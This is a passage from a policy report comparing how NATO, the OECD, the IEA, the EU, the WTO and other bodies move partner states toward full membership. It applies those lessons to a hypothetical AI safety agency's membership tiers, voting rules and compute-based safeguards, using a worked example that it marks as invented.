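The NATO row compares the dates in NATO's *Signatures of Partnership for Peace Framework Document* with the dates partners joined the alliance. Czechia, Hungary and Poland took five years, and seven other countries took ten. North Macedonia took 24, largely because Greece objected to its former name. Finland and Sweden took almost 30, but for most of that time they did not want to join. After they applied in May 2022, Finland joined in 11 months and Sweden in just under two years.

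Unbound Medicine's *Partnership for Peace (PFP)* notes that partners leave the programme when they join NATO. A list of current partners therefore leaves out every country that has gone on to become a full member.

The OECD and the IEA admitted new members in these years, but from outside their partner programmes. Eight countries joined the OECD between 2007 and 2021, and none was a Key Partner. Among the Key Partners, Brazil waited about 15 years for the OECD to open accession talks, in January 2022, and Indonesia waited nearly 17, until February 2024. The IEA has admitted Mexico, Lithuania and Latvia since it created association status, and none had been an association country.

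The two zeros in the table come from overlapping groups of countries. All five Key Partners also became IEA association countries, so the first two rows cover 15 different countries, not 20.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

The difference in the programmes' ages explains only part of the gap. Eleven years after the Partnership for Peace began, ten of its participants had joined NATO. The IEA's programme is now the same age, and none of its participants has become a full member. But seven of its 15 association countries have joined the programme since December 2020, when it had only eight, according to an archived IEA page.

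Some partners never wanted to become full members. Of the 18 remaining NATO partners, only Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine have officially sought membership. NATO has admitted 47% of all its partners, but 84% (16 of 19) of those that sought membership. The higher figure probably overstates the chance of admission, because a government that expects a refusal may never ask.

Organisations also pick candidates that are likely to succeed. On 16 May 2007 the OECD's members invited Chile, Estonia, Israel, Russia and Slovenia to begin membership talks, and offered the five future Key Partners closer cooperation instead (Finland Abroad, *OECD invites five countries to membership talks*, 2007). All the invited countries except Russia joined in 2010. The OECD said at the time that its reviews were too long and complex to cover more than a few countries at once. Because it had chosen which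 countries to start with, their success does not show that Key Partner status held the other five back.

NATO made a similar division within its partnership by launching a separate programme for countries that wanted to join. NATO's *Membership Action Plan (MAP)* (1999) describes the programme as help with preparing for "possible future membership". All seven countries that joined in 2004 had gone through it. The high upgrade rate therefore reflects this preparation and existing members' wish to expand the alliance, as well as the original partnership.

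A lower tier can also prepare states that do not yet want full membership. Finland and Sweden trained with NATO for decades as partners, which made joining easier once they decided to do so. A count taken in 2021 would have shown no progress toward membership for either country.

### India's bid to join the IEA

For India and the other IEA association countries, the main obstacle to full membership is legal. The IEA's founding treaty (reproduced in the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv) opens membership to OECD countries that are able and willing to meet its requirements. None of the 15 countries that entered the association programme belongs to the OECD.

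Industrialised countries founded the IEA in 1974, after an oil embargo exposed their dependence on imports. A member must have access to reserves equal to 90 days of its net oil imports, have a programme for cutting consumption by up to 10% in an emergency, and contribute when the members act together to relieve a shortage. But by the 2010s, much of the growth in energy demand was in countries that could not join.

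Association status was the IEA's response, and India took it up in March 2017. According to CSIS's *India Joins International Energy Agency as an Association Country*, India could then attend meetings of the IEA's standing groups, committees and working parties without waiting for an invitation. It could also work with the agency on data and policy, and it had priority access to training. It did not have to meet the rule that members hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. India's strategic reserve covered only 13 days in 2016, although that figure understates its position because members can count some oil held by companies towards the 90 days.

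In October 2023 India formally asked to become a full member of the IEA. Ministers from the agency's 31 member countries at the time met in Paris the following February and agreed to begin discussions. Senior officials strongly supported the request in public. The American energy secretary looked forward to "soon welcoming" India, and the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, said the world could not plan its energy future without India, according to IEA (2024).

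The treaty was still an obstacle to India's full membership. Nobuo Tanaka, who had begun the IEA's outreach to India as its executive director in 2007, said the members could either amend the treaty or keep it and give India a "quasi-full membership". Both options would need every member's agreement. An EU official said the EU supported closer ties with India "within the existing legal framework", according to S&P Global Commodity Insights' *EU supports IEA's closer ties with India 'within existing legal framework'* (2024). That wording leaves room for a special status but seems to offer little support for an amendment.

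The IEA has already tailored its terms to one country, Norway. An older IEA publication lists Norway as participating "by special agreement", and the treaty's table of votes has no entry for it, although the IEA counts Norway among its members. This is only a partial precedent for India because Norway, unlike India, belongs to the OECD.

Dividing the votes could cause a second difficulty. Each country in the treaty's table has three general votes, plus others that reflect its oil consumption. The United States has 42 of the 100 consumption votes, Japan 14 and Germany seven. India now uses more oil than Japan, so it could reasonably claim the second-largest share. A majority can admit a new member, but the treaty requires unanimity to redistribute the votes afterwards. Even if India met the OECD condition, one country could delay agreement on the terms of its entry.

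India's position had changed little by the next ministerial meeting, on 18 and 19 February 2026. The chair's summary in IEA (2026) welcomes "recent developments in India's membership discussions" but gives no date, condition or next step. Ministers issued no joint communiqué, which E&E News' *US succeeds in erasing climate from global energy body's priorities* calls unusual. Members were also dealing with a US threat to leave the agency over its work on climate change. The IEA still listed India as an association country that autumn, when it published *India's rapid renewables growth is strengthening its role in global energy markets*. By then India had been associated for more than nine years and had been waiting on its request for three.

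### Brazil and Colombia at the same meeting

| Country | OECD position | Earlier link with the IEA | Result in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Member | Accession process | Invitation to become the 33rd member |
| Brazil | In accession talks | Association since 2017 | Start of the accession process |
| India | Not a candidate | Association since 2017 | Members welcomed progress in discussions |
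| Viet Nam | Not a candidate | None as an association country | Association status |

Brazil and India became association countries in the same year. Brazil asked for membership almost two years after India did, but is now ahead of it. Brazil's ministers sent their letter in September 2025, according to IEA (2026), and the members agreed to open the accession process five months later. Brazil must now meet the rules on oil stocks, emergency measures and data.

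Colombia's energy minister said in the IEA's announcement that the country's invitation followed "more than four years" of technical work. Colombia had never been an association country, but it could go straight into the accession process because it had joined the OECD in 2020. To become a member, an invited country must also deposit its formal acceptance of the treaty, and in the autumn the IEA still listed Colombia among the countries seeking accession.

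The order in which the three countries have advanced matches their position in the OECD rather than their importance to the energy market, where India matters far more than Colombia. Later in 2026 the members also opened the accession process to Romania, another OECD candidate, which had applied only that March, according to the IEA. Being an OECD candidate seems to be enough to start the process, but Brazil and Romania will presumably have to join the OECD before they can finish it, unless the members change the treaty.

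India could apply to join the OECD, but that is a much larger commitment than joining an energy agency, because OECD committees would examine its policies in many fields unrelated to oil. Candidates must also be democracies with open markets, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s goal to join OECD by 2026 “achievable”*, so China could not use this route without changing its political system. An AI agency that limited membership to countries in an older organisation would create the same problem, and might train a state's officials for ten years and still be unable to admit that state.

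Even eligible countries can wait years to join. Chile joined the OECD in 2010 and was already seeking IEA membership in December 2020, but had not joined by late 2026. The expense of building up 90 days of oil reserves may be part of the reason.

### EU exemptions that fade and exemptions that last

The EU has long let some countries delay or avoid common rules, a practice known as "differentiated integration". The political scientists Frank Schimmelfennig and Thomas Winzen studied exemptions in the EU's treaties since the 1950s. In *Instrumental and Constitutional Differentiation in the European Union* (2014) and *Ever Looser Union?* (2020), they found that how long an exemption lasts depends largely on why the countries agreed to it.

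Exemptions that ease a new member's entry, which Schimmelfennig and Winzen call instrumental, usually disappear over time. A poorer country may need time to meet an expensive standard, while existing members may fear competition from its workers or farmers. Both problems tend to shrink as the new member adjusts, and the treaties usually set an end date for the exemptions.

Exemptions that protect national sovereignty or identity last much longer. These constitutional exemptions tend to arise when the EU moves into areas such as money, policing or defence, and the countries that obtain them are often rich and have sceptical publics. Denmark obtained several in the early 1990s. Its voters refused to give up the exemption from the euro in 2000 and the one on justice in 2015. They ended the defence exemption in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The government and the public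 had changed their view of the risk, as in Finland and Sweden before they joined NATO, and no deadline had forced the decision.

The rules on workers from the eight central and eastern European countries that joined the EU in 2004 are an example of an exemption that ended on schedule. Existing members could restrict these workers' access to jobs for two years. A country could then extend the restrictions for three years by notifying the European Commission, and for a final two if it faced a serious disturbance in its labour market. Continuing the exemption became harder at each stage, and it had to end after seven years. Germany and Austria used the full period, until 2011.

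The euro shows that a temporary status can last for decades when there is no deadline for ending it. Countries that joined the EU in 2004 accepted a duty to adopt the euro once they met its conditions, and the EU treats their position outside it as temporary. Poland, Hungary and Czechia still use their own currencies more than 20 years later. The treaties set no deadline, and a government that does not want the euro can avoid taking the last steps.

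This evidence does not prove that deadlines make exemptions end, because negotiators are more likely to accept an end date when they expect the problem to pass. Some of these exemptions would probably have ended without one. The countries were also full EU members, with votes and access to the EU's courts and funds. An associate of an AI agency would have less influence over when its restrictions ended.

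The distinction still helps in deciding which states should have a timetable. A country that stays an associate because it has no trained inspectors or incident-reporting law has a problem that money and time can reduce. It could agree on an end date with the agency and receive help to meet it. A country that objects to foreign inspectors in its data centres is more like Denmark. Given a deadline, its government would probably either refuse or make a promise it did not intend to keep. The agency would do better to ask again periodically and keep the route to membership open.

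### The WTO's five-year rule

The World Trade Organization (WTO) treats observer status for governments mainly as preparation for membership. Under its guidelines, observers other than the Holy See should begin accession negotiations within five years. A government that misses the deadline can ask for more time, but must describe its trade policies and its plans for joining.

Governments have largely kept to the rule if only applications are counted. By late 2024 nearly every observer other than the Holy See had applied to join, and the WTO had set up a working party to negotiate with each applicant. But some applications have made little progress. Libya applied in 2004, and 20 years later its working party had not held a first meeting. Andorra's met in 1999 and then became inactive. Algeria has been negotiating since 1987, before the WTO replaced the earlier trade agreement known as GATT.

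The rule covers only the start of negotiations, so a government can satisfy it by sending a letter. The deadline applies to the observer, although existing members can also cause delays, for instance by pressing for further concessions. Some applicants have faced war, sanctions or a shortage of trade officials, and others may be content to observe. The number of applications doesn't show which of these situations a government is in, and it is weak evidence of whether the deadline brought anyone closer to membership.

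An AI agency should be especially careful about removing a state that misses such a deadline for seeking full membership. A state that loses observer status at the WTO stops attending meetings, but an associate removed from an AI agency might also stop reporting its large data centres or warning others of dangerous incidents. The agency would then know less about that state.

### Keeping a tier from becoming permanent by default

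A better rule would put the deadline on the agency, which would have to assess each associate on a fixed schedule and answer any request for membership within a set time. A state could then remain in a lower tier by choice or because it had not met the conditions, but not because the agency had delayed a decision.

#### Published criteria

An assessment needs criteria that a government can check for itself. Most of the IEA's criteria qualify, since a country can count its oil reserves and read its own emergency laws. NATO has no fixed list of criteria and decides on each applicant separately. This gives its members more freedom, which makes sense when they are promising to defend the newcomer, but a candidate cannot know when it has done enough to join.

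For an AI agency, the conditions for full membership could include a safeguards agreement in force, a working system for reporting incidents and adequate security for model weights. Membership should not depend on another organisation's decision, as it does at the IEA. The founders should also agree on a formula that automatically adjusts votes and dues when a state joins. Otherwise, a member that had unsuccessfully opposed a state's admission could reopen the dispute when the agency reallocated votes.

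Published criteria can still keep states out if they are too demanding. Brazil asked to join the OECD in 2017, the same year the OECD adopted a framework for considering prospective members, but the OECD did not open talks with it until 2022. A state can prepare better when the conditions are clear, but existing members may still not want to add another voting member, so the agency also needs rules on how they decide.

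#### Scheduled reviews

The EU's rules on workers offer a better model for reviews than the WTO's deadline, because they made a restriction harder to keep over time. An AI agency could review each associate after three years and again after six. At the first review, the secretariat would list the conditions the state had not met and the help it needed. At the second review, if the state had met all the conditions and wanted to join, it would become a member unless two-thirds of the members voted against it.

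Under this rule, an applicant would become a member if the existing members did nothing. That would have helped a country in India's position, but only if the treaty had allowed it to join. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make it hard to exclude a state that met every published condition but that most members distrusted. The founders could lower the threshold to a simple majority. Either way, members would have to vote openly to exclude an applicant and could not let its request lapse.

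A state could meet some conditions after joining. The OECD's agreements with countries it has invited to talks since 2007 require them to report on unfinished reforms once they are members, according to its *Accession to the Organisation*. An AI agency could similarly give a state its vote before the state had finished a training programme or translated its rules. It should not postpone conditions on inspections or the security of dangerous models, because it would have less leverage once the state had a vote.

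#### Reasons for refusal

At the IEA, the executive director first determines whether a candidate meets the requirements, and the governing board then decides whether to admit it. An AI agency could separate the two steps in the same way and publish the initial finding. If the members refused a state that the secretariat considered qualified, everyone could see that the refusal was political. The members should have to name the condition the state had failed, say what evidence would change their minds, and say when they would reconsider.

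Security concerns would sometimes prevent members from fully explaining a refusal. A member might have intelligence that an applicant had helped a company steal model weights, but be unwilling to reveal how it knew. It could show the evidence to a small panel of officials from other members, who would report only whether it supported the refusal. The applicant would still learn less than it wanted, but a single government could not block it on security grounds without convincing the panel.

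#### A right to stay

Norway's voters have twice chosen a lesser status over EU membership, and an AI agency should let states make the same choice. At each review, an associate could state in writing that it wished to remain one. The statement would last until the next review and would not count against a later application for full membership. A new government could withdraw it at any time.

The right to remain an associate should not exempt a state from duties that depend on what it builds. If an associate crossed the compute threshold, the full safeguards would apply even if it still did not want a vote.

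#### Easier upgrades, harder entry

Making upgrades more reliable could make lower tiers harder to enter. IEA members can admit an association country with little risk because the status gives it no vote and no promise of one. According to the IEA, for example, they agreed unanimously to admit Nigeria in 2026. If each new associate could become a member after six years, existing members would examine it much more closely at the start, and a state they distrusted might not get in.

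An agency could limit this problem by offering associates two tracks. States that wanted to join would enter the first and accept its reviews and preparation. The others could take on the benefits and duties of an associate without a timetable for joining. Any state could move to the first track on request, and the agency could not refuse to assess it. The IEA already keeps separate lists of accession and association countries, but India has spent three years asking to move from association to accession.

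## Drafting the tiers: a worked example

Suppose 45 states set up an AI agency, 20 as full members and 25 as associates, and another 15 send observers. All figures in this example are invented. The agency's council, where every full member has a seat, adopts safety rules by a two-thirds majority. Full safeguards apply to any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips and any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.

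### The draft

| | Full member (20) | Associate (25) | Observer (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One each in the council and committees | One each in most committees; in the council, a joint vote on safety rules that bind associates | None |
| Speaking and proposals | Speaks and proposes anywhere | The same, except in closed security sessions; the council must record its objections | Speaks if the chair invites it; may send written comments |
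| Documents | All, with a security check for the most sensitive | All except security files, six weeks before a decision | Open documents, on the same day as everyone else |
| Duties | Light declaration below the threshold, full safeguards above it; incident reports; security standards for model weights; experts for inspections | The same declaration or safeguards; incident reports | Names a contact for incident warnings |
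| Dues | A share of the budget based on national income | A tenth of the full share, with no minimum | None |
| Benefits | Full incident analysis, joint model tests, computing time, large chip orders for inspected sites | Full incident analysis, training, some computing time, large chip orders for inspected sites | Basic warnings and published test methods |
| Route upward | None needed | Reviews after three and six years if it wants to join; otherwise it may stay | May apply for associate status at any time, with an answer within six months |

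The associates' committee votes follow the WHO's model, and the duty to record objections comes from CERN's Finance Committee. For observers, the draft borrows a distinction from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund for environmental projects in developing countries. Under the rules in GEF (2024), a person who may "attend" a council meeting can speak at the chair's invitation, while a person who may "observe" can only watch. The agency's observers would "attend" in this sense.

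The six-week rule exists because late papers weakened poorer countries in the tax talks. Sending observers their papers on the same day should be practical, since the GEF sends documents to everyone it invites at least four weeks before a regular meeting.

In this draft, a state's duties depend mainly on its computing power rather than its membership tier, because the IAEA also separates safeguards from membership. Associates pay dues at the rate CERN charges its associate members, but with no minimum payment. Large chip orders can go only to inspected sites, just as nuclear sales to India are limited to inspected facilities.

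The agency could also model its route from associate status to full membership on CERN's. CERN has one associate status with no time limit and another for states preparing for full membership, which normally lasts two to five years. A state can also switch from the preparatory status to the regular one. Cyprus asked to do so in March 2024, and CERN agreed the same month, noting that the country's involvement needed further development and funding before membership would benefit both sides. Associates preparing to join CERN may attend its sessions on European strategy, but regular associates may not. The agency could similarly let associates that want to join sit in on the council's long-term planning.

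### How many states must agree

If the 20 full members decide alone, 14 of them can adopt a rule that binds all 45 members and associates:

14 ÷ 45 = 31%

If a rule that binds associates also needs a majority of the 25 associates, another 13 states must agree:

(14 + 13) ÷ 45 = 60%

Several organisations already require two majorities. Tightening the limits in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, originally required support from parties that accounted for at least half of the chemicals' total consumption. UNEP's *The London Amendment* (1990) replaced this test with separate majorities of developing countries with low consumption and of all other parties. The GEF requires support from 60% of its participating states and from states that provided 60% of its funds. UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* gives exporting countries 1,000 votes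 as a group and importing countries the same number, and a decision without consensus needs two-thirds of the votes cast in each group.

These rules can matter even if nobody votes. Jakobeit (2004), in *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, reports that the GEF's council held no formal vote in its first ten years. Its members estimated how a vote would go and adjusted their positions. But Jakobeit found that some developing countries' representatives lacked the expertise to use this influence.

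In all three cases, the groups with separate majorities consist of full participants. Giving associates a joint vote goes further, and full members could fairly ask why they should pay ten times as much as associates. The draft therefore reserves the budget, senior appointments and access to security files for full members.

#### The cost in speed

A second majority need not cause much delay if both groups vote on the same day. Most of the delay comes from consulting more governments and rewriting texts that one group rejects. At the GEF, members can normally hold a formal vote only at the meeting after the one where they receive the motion. Regular meetings are in June and December, so the wait is usually about six months. The GEF can also decide in writing in as little as two weeks, but a single objection sends the matter to the next meeting.

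In the draft, a vote takes place six weeks after the agency circulates a proposal. If the associates reject it, a revised text needs another six weeks. At the training speed Scher and colleagues assume, a data centre with 1,000 H100 chips could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the first six weeks and seven in the full 12 weeks.

The agency therefore needs an emergency power. Fourteen members could immediately tighten a safety rule for everyone, but the change would lapse after 90 days unless a majority of associates confirmed it. Members could not renew the same measure without the associates' approval, or they might keep it in force indefinitely by renewing it every 90 days.

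#### New ways to block a rule

Seven full members can block any safety rule, because only 13 would remain to support it. The joint vote also lets 13 associates block a rule. A government that could not persuade seven members might therefore pressure the associates, many of which depend on foreign chips or loans.

Absences could make it much easier to block the rule. Suppose only 15 of the 25 associates come to a meeting. If the rule needs a majority of all 25, then 13 of those present must support it, so three can block it. If only votes cast count, eight votes are enough when all 15 vote, but the agency then needs a quorum so that a handful of associates cannot decide for the rest. With a quorum of 13, three of the 15 could still block the rule by walking out.

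The cocoa treaty deals with a similar problem by lowering its quorum on the second day of a session. The agency could hold another meeting a week later with a quorum of nine, so seven of the 15 associates would have to leave to stop the vote. If only nine came, five could approve the rule on behalf of all the associates. Together with 14 members, they would make up 19 of the 45 states, or 42%, less than the 60% the joint vote seems to ensure.

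The cocoa treaty also requires another vote within 48 hours if three or fewer members on either side block a decision. This prevents a few countries from holding up business for months. The agency should not copy this rule, because a small associate could find it hard to withstand two days of phone calls from powerful governments.

#### Consent as a narrower right

Another option is for 14 members to adopt a rule that binds each associate only if it agrees. No associate could then delay the rule for anyone else. With everyone present, the three options compare as follows:

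| Rule | States needed to adopt it | Share of the 45 | States that can block it | States it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members decide alone | 14 members | 31% | 7 members | 45 |
| Joint vote | 14 members and 13 associates | 60% | 7 members or 13 associates | 45 |
| Consent | 14 members | 31% | 7 members | 20 to 45 |

The weakness of requiring consent is that rules cover states unevenly, as with the IAEA's small quantities protocol. If 15 associates accept a rule and ten refuse, it binds 35 states, but the ten may be the ones it was meant for.

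The ozone treaty gives states a reason to accept its controls. For each chemical, it treats a state that has not accepted the controls as a non-party, and parties must ban trade in that chemical with non-parties. A state that refuses one set of controls therefore loses that trade but is not cut off from the rest of the treaty.

The draft uses the joint vote to change rules that associates already follow, such as lowering the compute threshold. A new kind of duty, such as letting inspectors interview researchers, binds only the associates that consent to it. An associate that refuses loses the benefits that depend on that duty but keeps the others.

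### Four states in the draft

#### A small state with no large data centre

This state has 400 advanced chips at two universities and employs one official who works on AI. Associate status suits it fairly well because the annual declaration is light and the dues are small. If the agency's budget is $200 million and the state's full share is 0.05%, it would owe $100,000 as a full member and $10,000 as an associate.

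However, its official cannot attend every committee, so the state will often miss its vote. The cocoa treaty lets a member authorise another member on the same side of the market to vote for it, under its instructions, and counts the absent member as present. The amended draft lets associates do the same, but no delegate may carry more than two votes besides their own. With this limit, it takes at least five delegates to cast the 13 votes of a full majority, whereas one regional power could otherwise collect them all.

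The state may also fail to build an incident-reporting system because the agency never provided the training it promised. Under the ozone treaty, a developing country can formally tell the other parties that it cannot comply because promised money or technology did not arrive. They cannot then start non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to consider the problem. The draft should include the same protection, but not for failing to report a new data centre, since that takes only a letter.

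#### A host of rented computing capacity

Another associate has 40,000 advanced chips in three data centres. A foreign company owns them and rents nearly all the capacity to customers abroad. The state has no important AI developer, but it is well above the threshold and is subject to full safeguards. It has a full member's most demanding duty but no council vote of its own, and its first review may be three years away.

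The amended draft lets such a state request its review as soon as its safeguards agreement takes effect. If it meets the other conditions, it can become a full member without waiting for the six-year review.

Dues based on national income also fit this state badly. With a 0.3% share of the $200 million budget, it pays $60,000 as an associate, while inspecting its three sites might cost the agency $2 million a year. Charging the state the difference would be unfair because most of the profit goes abroad. The data centres' owner should pay an inspection fee instead.

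The right to refuse new duties is a more serious problem. The host could turn down a new inspection method and advertise itself to developers who want to avoid it. Losing chip deliveries would not deter it much if it already had 40,000 chips. The ozone treaty limited a similar risk. It let developing countries delay its controls for ten years only if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year, and it forbade them to exceed that level during the delay. The amended draft removes the right to refuse new duties for sites above the compute threshold. Those duties are decided by the joint vote and bind every host.

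#### A chip-equipment supplier without a leading AI developer

The Netherlands and Japan show that a country can matter a great deal as a supplier without leading in AI models. Ho and colleagues noted in 2023 that both had joined the United States in blocking sales of some chips and chip-making equipment to China. The draft requires an associate of this kind to do little more than declare its own chips, and does not require it to report sales of the equipment other countries use to make theirs.

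The obvious amendment would require the supplier state to report those sales and refuse buyers that do not accept the agency's chip rules. But it would let 14 members, perhaps none of them suppliers, write a ban under which the state's largest company would lose an important customer. The joint vote offers the state little protection, because it has only one of the associates' 25 votes.

Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" might gain seats on their proposed Executive Council. A supplier could also apply for full membership of this agency, but it would have one vote in 20. A more direct remedy could follow the cocoa treaty, which groups countries by their role in the market and bases most of their votes on how much they trade. If three states make the essential equipment, rules on its sale could require two of them to agree, in addition to the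 usual majorities.

Two governments could then block an equipment rule that all the others wanted. They could probably defeat the rule anyway by continuing to issue export licences, so the amendment mostly makes explicit a power they already have. It should cover only equipment sales, because otherwise suppliers could demand concessions on unrelated subjects.

#### A capable state that refuses inspection

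The last state has several leading AI developers, makes many of its own chips and will not admit inspectors. The draft can offer it only observer status. It would get basic warnings, its only duty would be to name a contact, and the agency would learn almost nothing about its developers. Even a rule that all 45 members and associates supported might then not cover a large part of the world's computing power. That gap would show up in a consumption test like the ozone treaty's original one, but not in a count of states.

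The draft needs a fourth status, a partner agreement that lasts four years. A partner state would report serious incidents and give notice of its largest training runs. In exchange, it would receive full incident analysis and could join tests if it shared its own results. It would get no vote, computing time or large chip orders. Under the invented payoffs used earlier, this offer could attract a state that refuses membership without drawing hesitant states away from it, but a state with its own chips and models might still turn it down.

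The agency could not verify the notices, so it should label them as unverified in its reports. It could at least compare the notices with chip purchases, electricity use and the models that companies later release.

The ozone treaty also allows trade with a non-party that has submitted its data and that the parties find fully compliant. A similar clause would suit Taiwan, which could accept inspection but might be unable to sign. The clause would not help the refusing state, because the agency could not find that state compliant without the checks it rejects.

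### Signs that the scheme is failing

**Associates stop attending.** If only 12 associates take part in joint votes, in person or by proxy, the agency cannot reach its normal quorum. Attendance can also look healthy when a few delegates cast most of the votes as proxies. The agency should publish how many associates sent their own specialist and how many proposed a change to a text. A steady fall in both would suggest that governments no longer expect to influence the rules.

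If developers move to lightly bound states, the earliest sign might be a group of data centres just below the threshold. A company could put 900 chips at each of ten sites and have 9,000 in total without triggering full safeguards. The light declarations should name the owner of each site so that the agency can add up each owner's chips. The agency should also look for sudden growth in rentals in states that have partner agreements or no status at all.

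**Full members drop to a lower tier.** Suppose five full members become associates. A two-thirds majority of the remaining 15 would then take only ten votes, so in an emergency 22% of the 45 states could bind all of them for 90 days, down from 31%. The remaining members would also have to cover most of the lost dues. Late payments and requests for discounts may be the first signs that members are considering the move, especially if they receive few benefits. The agency should allow such moves only at the start of a budget period, which would give it time to find out why members want to give up full membership.

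**Observers join a rival body.** Fifteen days after WAICO's first 29 signatures, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam also signed, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). An observer can join a rival without leaving the agency, so a clearer warning sign is that it then stops sending officials, stops taking part in incident warnings or adopts reporting rules that conflict with the agency's.

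**Reviews are late or change nothing.** The agency should publish a list of overdue reviews and how late each one is. If a review is more than six months late, the associate's request for membership should go on the agenda of the next council meeting, with whatever findings the secretariat has. Even reviews held on time can achieve little. The OECD tells its committees to review their plans for partners at least every two years, yet in one committee three Key Partners have not moved up since 2013.
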